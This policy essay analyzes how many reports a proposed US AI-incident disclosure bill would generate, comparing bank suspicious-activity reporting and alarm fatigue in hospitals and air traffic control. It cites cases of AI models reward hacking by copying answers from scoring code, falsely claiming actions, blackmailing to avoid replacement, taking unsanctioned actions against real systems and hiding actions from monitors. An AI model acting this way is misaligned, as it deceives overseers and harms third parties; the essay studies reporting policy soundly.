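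In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process, Hoefer reports. Federal officials could therefore start receiving behavior reports before Congress has defined what they should cover.

Other countries offer no tested precedent either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. It found 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, but no binding duty to report a near miss in any of them.

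Two non-binding texts cover more than harm that has already happened. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines near misses but leaves the provider to judge whether one is important enough to report. South Korea's 2026 guidelines for the financial sector leave less room for judgment, since companies should report immediately when an AI incident that risks becoming systemic "has occurred or may occur".

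On this point the Korean text goes further than anything in Europe, and a few years of Korean figures would be useful. But the guidelines are voluntary, set no penalty, and apply to banks and similar firms, not to the companies that build the models. Schwab and colleagues did not include the US or China in their survey. They also warn that most of the reporting provisions leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined, so the number of reports filed under them would be a poor measure of how many serious incidents occur.

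### How often models misbehave

Without a count of reports, the next best evidence is how often testers and developers catch models doing something the bill would cover. These rates come from very different situations.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported how often o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, cheated by exploiting a task's scoring instead of doing the task. In one case, o3 took the correct answer from the scoring program, which had already computed it, and submitted it as its own. METR found cheating in 0.7% of attempts on a broad set of mostly software tasks and in 30.4% of attempts on a set of AI research problems. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research problems partly because o3 could see their full scoring code.

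Much of this cheating could count as an attempt to "deceive evaluators". The bill's exclusion would not cover it, because METR designed the tests to measure ability, not to provoke cheating. The tasks were ordinary technical work, so safety filters against dangerous requests had little bearing on the result. But the result may not carry over to other models and uses. The tasks were hard, o3 is now an old model, and a program graded the work, whereas an agent that books meeting rooms has no scoring code to exploit.

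In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reported behavior closer to the bill's main concern. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs (about 8%). Schwab and colleagues describe them as actions against real systems and people during capability testing. Even if the runs were a random sample, there were so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%.

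They weren't a random sample of what agents do at work. Capability testers often switch off a model's filters, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, because they want to know what the model can do, not how often it refuses. They also set long, difficult goals, which give an agent more chances and reasons to overstep. Multiplying 8% by the number of agents in ordinary use would therefore mean very little.

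Developers' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, include both high and low rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. The conversations tested were meant to represent real ChatGPT traffic, so these rates are much closer to normal use than those from a hacking test. The deception included claims about actions the model had not taken. Whether H.R. 9477 covers such deception depends on whether an ordinary user is an "operator", a word the bill doesn't define. If so, a service producing a million reasoning responses a day would generate about 21,000 candidate reports daily at GPT-5's rate.

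Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model attempted blackmail 84% of the time in one version of a fictional scenario. The model learned from office emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The exclusion is meant for results like this, provided the developer can show that they are weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

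Developers' disclosures give a count but not a rate. An executive at the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents in training or evaluation. By his own tally, the real number is probably above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

His company sells security products. The pace also may not last, because the labs were partly working through a backlog of old cases. If it did, 30 to 80 cases in four months would be about 90 to 240 a year. Developers found, checked and chose to publish these cases, so a duty to report every petty attempt should produce many more.

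### An illustration

Anthropic has given a figure of 30,000 agents running at once. Everything else in this example is an assumption. If each agent completes 10 tasks a day, every day of the year, the total is 300,000 tasks a day, or 109.5 million a year. The example also assumes that the developer notices all qualifying behavior and files one report for each task in which it occurs.

| Assumed rate of qualifying behavior | Reports a day | Reports a year |
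|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 100 | 3,000 | 1,095,000 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 30 | 10,950 |
| 1 task in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | about 110 |

The highest rate is close to METR's lower figure for o3 and would overwhelm a small office. The lowest would produce about as many reports in a year as the labs' public disclosures would lead us to expect, and a few people could read them all. The true rate for ordinary work could be almost anywhere in this range, or outside it. The totals depend just as much on the number of tasks. If each agent did 100 short tasks a day, they would be ten times higher. If each did one long task a day, they would be ten times lower, unless longer tasks also gave agents more opportunities to misbehave.

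These figures cover only one developer. They leave out the capability clauses, which would probably add only a few reports for each new model, and they may leave out customers' agents, depending on whether Anthropic's figure includes them.

Developers miss some qualifying tasks and flag some that don't qualify. In the middle row's scenario, an automatic monitor that flagged 90% of the qualifying tasks and 0.1% of the others would correctly flag about 9,900 tasks a year and wrongly flag about 109,500. Only about 8% of its flags would be right, for the same reason that the filter in the earlier example produced mostly false alarms.

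A flag with an 8% chance of being right hardly gives the developer a reasonable belief, so the developer could probably have a person check it before the seven days began. Someone would then have to check about 327 flags a day. A company that found this too expensive could make the monitor less sensitive, which the bill wouldn't prohibit. Or it could forward the flags unchecked, and Commerce would receive nearly 120,000 reports a year instead of 10,950.

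Most of the confirmed reports would still be noise for a regulator looking for catastrophes, because the model had only tried to get around something minor, such as a blocked website. If 20 of the 10,950 reports in the middle row described precursors to a catastrophe, precision would be about 0.2%.

### What counts as one report

So far each report has described one task, but H.R. 9477 doesn't require that. The duty applies to "reportable activity", which could mean a single act or a month of similar acts. A report must give the date or approximate period in which the developer discovered the information, and developers must file supplements as they learn more. Both provisions would allow a company to put repeated behavior into one report and keep adding to it. The FRONTIER Act suggests a separate report for each incident, since each report must give "the date of such incident".

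Real cases show how much the total depends on the choice of what to count as one incident. The Hugging Face breach could be counted as about 17,600 actions, about 700 agents or one event. Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications in May and August, which could be 20 reports, two or one. TechRadar also mentions a malicious software package that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed, so one act by a model had 15 victims. Differences of this kind may explain some of the gap between the 30 disclosed accounts and the executive's tally of more than 80.

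The middle row of the illustration can be recounted in four ways, on the assumption that a separate agent handles each task and each offending agent takes 1.9 unsanctioned actions (the average in UK AISI's 10 affected runs). A typical event is also assumed to involve five agents, and all the events in a year are assumed to result from 30 causes, such as a badly written instruction or a flaw in how the developer trained the model.

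| One report for each | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| Action | about 20,800 |
| Agent | 10,950 |
| Event | 2,190 |
| Shared cause | 30 |

The largest total is almost 700 times the smallest, even though the models behave identically in all four rows. Most changes to the list of reportable behaviors would have a smaller effect. Nobody can therefore compare two developers' totals, or one developer's totals from different years, without knowing that they were counted the same way.

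Precision also changes with the reporting unit. If the 20 precursors in the middle row came from 5 of the 30 causes, about 17% of the cause-level reports would describe precursors, compared with 0.2% of the agent-level reports. But a developer usually learns the cause of an event by investigating it, and H.R. 9477 allows seven days. By then the developer may know only that several agents did similar things. If it wrongly groups them in one report, the one agent that was hiding its actions from a monitor could appear as just another example of agents retrying blocked websites. If it files separately to be safe, the number of reports rises back toward the agent-level count.

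The penalties favor filing separate reports. The bill sets no penalty for filing the same account 700 times, but Commerce could treat a wrongly combined report as a failure to report some of the behavior in it, with a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

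## Bank reports of suspicious activity: how penalties produce excess reports

Since 1996, US banks have had a duty to report suspicious activity that has the same imbalance as H.R. 9477. The trigger is vague, and the government can fine a bank for failing to report but does not fine it for reporting too much. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, which lets police, prosecutors and regulators search them. Thirty years of filings give some idea of how much noise such a duty produces and what happens to it.

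### What banks must report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), banks file two main kinds of report. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. This takes no judgment, but launderers know the threshold and can split a large deposit into smaller ones (structuring). In 1996 the government therefore added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank files when it judges a transaction to be suspicious.

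According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if a completed or attempted transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer designed the transaction to evade a reporting requirement. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

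*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers couldn't plan around an explicit rule and banks would have to keep learning how laundering works. The vagueness also means that a bank can rarely be sure it is safe not to report a doubtful transaction.

Banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 12% more than three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.105 million for the calendar year, up 7.99% on 2024. The three-month difference in dates is too small to explain the gap, so the two sources probably count different things, but both totals are rising. In 2004 the total was below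 700,000, although regulators have since required more kinds of firm to file.

Banks file some SARs without suspecting anything. Cannabis is legal in many states but not under federal law, and about 80% of the SARs on cannabis businesses record only that the customer is one, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). FinCEN's rules require banks to file these reports. The reports add noise, but they aren't defensive filings, and lower penalties would not get rid of them.

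### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Takáts modeled defensive filing as a game between one bank and the government over a single transfer of money.

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it learns whether the transfer looks suspicious or normal, though this signal is sometimes wrong. If it doesn't, it knows too little to file a report.
2. A bank that has monitored the transfer decides whether to report it.
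3. The government sees only whether a report arrived, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows about its customer. It then decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent transfer.

The bank can't defend itself afterward by showing that the transfer looked normal at the time, because nobody can recreate what its staff knew. It therefore compares the cost of filing, *c*, with the expected cost of silence. If *q* is the probability that the transfer is laundering, *I* the probability that the government would discover this without a report, and *F* the fine, the bank files whenever

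*qIF* > *c*.

Even a normal-looking transfer has a small chance of being money laundering. If the fine for failing to report laundering is large enough, the bank will report normal-looking transfers too, and the government will no longer be able to tell from the reports which transfers the bank suspected.

As an invented example, suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $50 a transfer and filing a report costs $100. In Takáts's model the government can adjust its effort, but in this example it always discovers 10% of unreported laundering.

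| Fine per unreported case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $68,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| About $68,000 to $892,000 | Reports transfers that look suspicious | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports every transfer | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

If investigators have time to check 500 transfers, they will find about 42 cases of laundering among the 1,080 selective reports. If the bank files 10,000 reports, they can only pick at random and will find about 5, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

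Takáts concludes that a moderate fine is best. An excessive fine is worse than none, because the bank pays for monitoring and filing while the government learns nothing from either. Officials who don't know at what level a fine becomes excessive should therefore prefer to set it too low rather than too high.

The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because greater harm leads the government to investigate harder, which already raises the bank's expected penalty. If the government in the example discovered 20% of unreported laundering, the bank would report everything once the fine reached $446,000. At a constant fine of $600,000, this higher discovery rate would raise the bank's reports from 1,080 to 10,000.

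His other proposal is to charge banks for each report. Every extra report makes the others less informative, and at present the bank isn't charged for that. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the upper limit on a useful fine from $892,000 to almost $1.8 million, while the lower limit would rise only from $68,000 to $80,000. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks would still pay for each extra report without the industry losing money. Takáts also suggests a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record.

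A fee matters most when monitoring is expensive. If monitoring cost $800 a transfer instead of $50, and filing still cost $100, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything, so no fine would produce selective reports.

### How well the model fits real banks

The US record that Takáts examined largely fits the model. Fines and restitution grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and the number of SARs grew quickly, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN warned of defensive filing, saying that banks increasingly believed they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

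The trends do not prove that fines caused the decline in prosecutions. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed for other reasons, especially after September 2001. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same. He calls the evidence scattered and offers his proposals for debate.

Better evidence comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data to compare how banks' reporting changed after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed the inspection with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, which complicates the view that penalties produce excess reports.

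This fits the model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine passes the upper limit. But it means a jump in filings after a crackdown is not by itself evidence of defensive filing. The form of the pressure may also matter, because an inspector can examine how a bank monitors its customers and chooses what to report, while a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

### What happens to the reports

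The government mostly lacks data on what share of SARs investigators follow up, which would be the obvious test of whether the filing is useful. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use bank reports or whether the reports affect their cases, according to the ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks in any detail which reports were useful. In 2024 GAO was still calling for a consistent way to track outcomes.

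Plenty of evidence shows that investigators use the reports in general. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% of personnel said they used them. However, law enforcement accessed only 5.4% of individual currency transaction reports, according to a GAO finding cited by the House Financial Services Committee (2026). That figure is a poor guide to the share of SARs accessed, because banks file currency transaction reports whether or not they suspect anything.

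FinCEN's figures allow two rough estimates for SARs. The first is based on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigations. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of the investigations the IRS opened began with a BSA report, and 89.3% of those began with a SAR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticizes the reporting system, estimates that the IRS conducted 2,631 investigations in 2025. If so, about 275 of them started with a SAR, or roughly one for every 17,000 SARs filed that year.

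In the second estimate, subjects of FBI investigations across the five investigative programs that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025, or about 0.4% of the year's total.

Neither figure measures the precision of SARs. Both omit most of the use of the reports, which 464 agencies can search. A report that correctly describes laundering may also not lead to an investigation because nobody had time to pursue it. Still, even if SARs began twenty times as many investigations as the IRS figure shows, that would be about one investigation for every 870 reports.

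### Unread reports as a database

These ratios matter less if nobody needs to read each report when it arrives. An investigator who already has a suspect can search the database for the suspect's name, accounts and associates. A SAR that looked trivial when the bank filed it may years later link two people who claim never to have met.

FinCEN's figures show that investigators do use the reports this way. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases IRS investigators opened had at least one BSA report associated with the main subject. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of 437 per case, in 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for a FinCEN award. Analysts also study reports in bulk. FinCEN examined 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling and found that money services businesses had filed about 97% of them.

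Investigators who search the database can read the names, amounts and narrative in a report, which remain useful even when the bank had little reason to file. This also weakens Takáts's assumption that the government learns only whether the bank filed a report, which is why indiscriminate filing destroys the information in his model.

The usual figures for how much agencies use the database are limited evidence of its usefulness. Agencies ran 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, but 61.38 million came from federal partners whose own systems connect to the data. Such systems can run searches in bulk, and the total does not show how many searches found anything useful. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% of respondents said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether nonrespondents held different views.

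The IRS figures also show that bank reports help investigate known suspects much more often than they reveal new ones. Nearly nine in ten cases had a related report, but only about one in nine began with one. A regulator hoping to prevent the first AI catastrophe needs reports that reveal problems it doesn't already know about. It could still look for trends across reports of minor misbehavior, but the reports would need common searchable fields, such as the model version and the type of act, just as bank reports have names and account numbers.

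### What FinCEN changed in 2025 and 2026

Treasury officials now say they want banks to spend less time on reports of little value. On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators issued the FAQ answers that set out the SAR standard above. FinCEN (2025) quoted a Treasury official who said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

According to the FinCEN document, a bank doesn't have to file a SAR merely because a customer's transactions are close to $10,000, and it doesn't have to document a decision not to file. After filing a SAR, it doesn't have to conduct a separate review to see whether the activity has continued, or follow FinCEN's 90-day schedule for reporting continuing activity.

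Banks had not been legally required to repeat reviews of reported customers or to document decisions not to file. FinCEN suggested in October 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time this became an expectation that they would also review each reported customer again. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* describes similar pressure from regulators to file low-value reports of possible structuring. Documentation affects a bank's decision to file more directly, because a bank that has to justify not filing in writing saves little work by not filing.

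The answers do not change the law, so their effect depends on bank examiners. When the answers came out, the examiners' manual still contained conflicting guidance, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN And Banking Agencies Release Updated SAR Guidance* (2025).

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that comes closer to Takáts's advice on penalties. Under the proposal, once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering program, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running that program (FinCEN, 2026). The agency also accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, but Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (October 26, 2026) lists no final version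 of either.

Penalties for serious violations remain heavy. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

The proposal does not change the SAR requirements themselves, as Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes. The $5,000 threshold dates from the 1990s, and inflation has steadily extended it to transactions of lower real value. A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $10,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. FinCEN's director said senior Treasury officials might act on the thresholds themselves, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). None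 of these measures would charge banks for filing.

The published counts are too early to show whether any of this has reduced the number of reports. Fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before FinCEN issued its answers, and the calendar-year total includes less than three months of filings after them. FinCEN claims an estimated $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), but costs can fall while banks file just as many reports.

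### Banks have to look, and developers can choose

Heavy penalties could have worse effects in AI than in banking because developers have more control than banks do over what they know. A bank has to record every transfer to do business, and the law requires it to run a program to detect suspicious ones. It can save money by monitoring transfers less closely, but it can't avoid a penalty that way. In Takáts's model, a bank pays a fine when the government proves laundering that the bank failed to report, even if the bank hadn't monitored the transfer.

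A developer chooses how many of its agents' actions to log, how long to keep the logs, and how sensitive to make its monitors. H.R. 9477 wouldn't require a developer to look for incidents, so one that hasn't looked will often have nothing to be fined for.

If the bank in the example had the same protection, not monitoring would cost it nothing, however high the fine. Monitoring, filing and the risk of a fine would together cost it $50 a transfer with no fine, and up to $150 with a fine high enough to make it report everything. A higher fine would therefore lead the bank to report more of the suspicious activity it saw, but would also give it a reason to monitor less.

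Developers have other reasons to monitor their models. They can lose customers and face lawsuits if an agent breaks into another company, and they need to find faults to fix them. Heavy penalties would therefore probably not end monitoring, but they might discourage extra checks on routine internal use, where a precursor could appear long before it caused trouble outside the company. This prediction is based on incentives alone, without measurements from AI companies.

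A legislature could require AI developers to monitor for incidents, as banks must monitor for suspicious activity, and fine them for missing incidents they should have found. Takáts's result on expensive monitoring would then apply. If properly checking an agent's work costs far more than filing a report on it, a fine large enough to make developers check could also make them report nearly everything.

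## Hospital and air traffic alarms: what false alarms do to attention

FinCEN's figures show how many reports banks file, but not how a stream of mostly useless reports affects the people who must respond to them. Hospitals and air traffic control centers have better evidence of this effect because their systems log each alarm and sometimes the response.

### How many hospital alarms are false

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units at one San Francisco medical center for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, because the hospital allowed sound only for alarms it considered clinically important. The remaining 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per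 day. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm from their monitors about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six audible types against the stored heart tracings and other readings. They judged 88.8% of them false, so precision was about 11%. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal within minutes, to 97% for an abnormally slow rhythm. A patient brushing their teeth can produce what looks like a lethal rhythm on the monitor.

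Even true alarms were often useless. The researchers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes, in six patients, were all life-threatening. An AI regulator would face the same problem with accurate reports of harmless model behavior.

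A few patients also set off many of the alarms. One accounted for 45% of all the alarms checked, because the heart signal was weak at most of the electrodes and the monitor did not use the one where it was strong. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the limit of 130 and nobody raised the limit.

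The systematic review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that up to 85–99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and that responding to alarms takes 35% of a nurse's working time.

### Whether the noise causes fatigue

Drew and colleagues measured the alarms but not how nurses responded to them. They illustrate the danger of alarm fatigue with a patient's death that drew wide press coverage in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators called this "indicative of alarm fatigue which contributed to the patient's death".

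Evidence linking the number of alarms to the amount of fatigue is much weaker. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* and found that the field has no agreed definition of the term. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure it either, and that most simply accept that more alarms probably mean more fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in fatigue scores between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though a survey that small could easily miss a real difference.

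Response times are better evidence than questionnaires. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Ten extra alarms an hour were associated with confirmation times about two seconds longer for low-severity alarms and less than a tenth of a second longer for high-severity ones.

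So busy staff slowed down mainly where delay mattered least. But confirming an alarm can mean just silencing it, and comparing busy hours with quiet ones can't show how years of false alarms affect a person.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In laboratory experiments, people learn roughly how often an alarm is true and adjust their response rate to match. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to roughly a quarter of all alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

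Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, a person who responds to 25 at random will catch about 6 of the true ones and make the right decision about 63 times. Ignoring every alarm is more accurate, with 75 right decisions, and responding to every alarm is safer, because it catches all 25 true ones.

People also respond more slowly when many warnings are false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, offered participants bonuses for responding quickly to warnings while doing another task well. Participants mostly responded fast when at least 39% of the warnings were true and slowly when only 25% were, according to a summary by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

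Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. Each participant controlled product quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, which changed the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, participants had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, they responded to only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all alarms when 70% or more were true. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

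The later experiments let participants look up the true state of a container before deciding, at the cost of time on their other work.

| Experiment | Checking an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | One | Ignore |
| 2 | Took about 8 seconds | One | Check |
| 3 | Took about 14 seconds | One | Check |
| 4 | Possible | Two | Ignore |

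Participants who could check the alarms almost never ignored them, even when nine in ten were false. In the second experiment, participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but on only 82% when it was 70%, because they trusted the better alarm and often skipped the check. But checking interfered with their other task. Among participants whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, those who could check completed about 19% less of that task than those in the first experiment, who couldn't.

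Making the check almost twice as long had little effect on responses, but adding a second competing task affected them much more. With the added task, most alarms with 10% precision again went unanswered, while checking remained the most common response at 30% precision.

### Desensitization or a reasonable choice

"Alarm fatigue" usually covers two different problems. A desensitized nurse no longer notices the alarm, or notices it and feels no urgency. Another nurse may hear it, judge that it is probably false, and stay with a patient who needs her. In both cases, a true alarm goes unanswered. Fewer alarms should help the first nurse, but the second needs more accurate alarms or a quicker way to check them.

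Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable even when missing an emergency would be costly. If *p* is precision, *M* the cost of a missed emergency and *R* the cost of a needless response, responding is worthwhile whenever

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*R*.

At the 11% precision in San Francisco, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does more than eight times as much harm as a needless response. A missed cardiac arrest is far worse than eight walks to a bedside. But *R* also includes whatever the nurse leaves undone elsewhere, so it rises with the number of alarms and the number of patients who need her.

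Much of the laboratory evidence is consistent with people making a reasonable choice about how to respond to alarms. Getty and colleagues found their participants' strategies "essentially optimal" for the rewards on offer. Manzey and colleagues' participants checked unreliable alarms when they had time, so they had not become numb to them. But none of these experiments could show how months of hospital shifts affect people's responses, and Manzey and colleagues penalized misses and false alarms equally, which no hospital would do.

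Drug-safety alerts appear when a doctor enters a prescription that may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. They provide evidence from real work, because reviewers can judge afterward whether a doctor was right to override an alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate alone is weak evidence that doctors have stopped paying attention.

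*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of them. The researchers then examined eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks that included heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Although the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, these providers still dismissed some warnings they should have followed.

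Some alerts deserve little attention. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of the 382 alerts examined (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

Overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys look more like desensitization. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers who had received more than 20 such alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who had received fewer. Reviewers found only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate. Repeated exposure may have made prescribers less responsive, but the cause could also run the other way, since a doctor who habitually overrides an alert and keeps prescribing the same drug will see the alert again.

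### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Investigators have partly blamed some collisions on controllers who had heard too many false alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested this on real traffic between airports. The researchers used aircraft tracks around 495 alerts to work out whether each alert was true, whether the controller changed an aircraft's course, and when. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%.

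Centers with more false alerts also had more alerts that drew no response. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers in those centers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. A conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that higher false-alert rates were not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other.

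Wickens and colleagues explain this by the fact that controllers watch the traffic themselves and had often issued a course change before the alert appeared. Controllers therefore learned little from the alerts, and were right not to respond to false ones. They depended more on the system when the paths of a pair of aircraft were hard to picture. The researchers concluded that the alert software needed no major change, except possibly to help with those difficult cases.

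The study is good evidence that false alerts don't necessarily make skilled people careless, but it covered only five facilities and a fairly reliable alert. Even at the highest false-alert rate, 42% of alerts were true, just above the level at which Getty and colleagues' participants still responded quickly. The air traffic result is consistent with the laboratory results, and it can't be extended to an alarm with a precision of 11%, let alone 1%. Such alarms exist in aviation. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts who examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system classified 313 as false.

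Other American figures are higher than those of Wickens and colleagues. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. The figures therefore can't be used to test whether controllers ignore alerts they should follow, because a true alert that was ignored could have been counted as a nuisance.

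More false alarms can improve performance if they replace misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots steer while an imperfect alert helped them watch for other aircraft. In one experiment the alert made as many misses as false alarms, and in another it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less readily with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better, presumably because they could relax when it was silent. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified. However, about 72% of the second alert's basic two-level warnings were true, and broad AI reporting rules are unlikely to reach that precision.

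### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

The San Francisco hospital could have silenced a third of the rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, without losing a warning, by changing one setting. Its monitors sounded 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment in hospital. About 95% were false, and none was associated with a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but the hospital had chosen to make this alarm audible. Restoring the default would have raised the precision of the remaining rhythm alarms only from 11% to 14%, because most of the other types were usually false as well.

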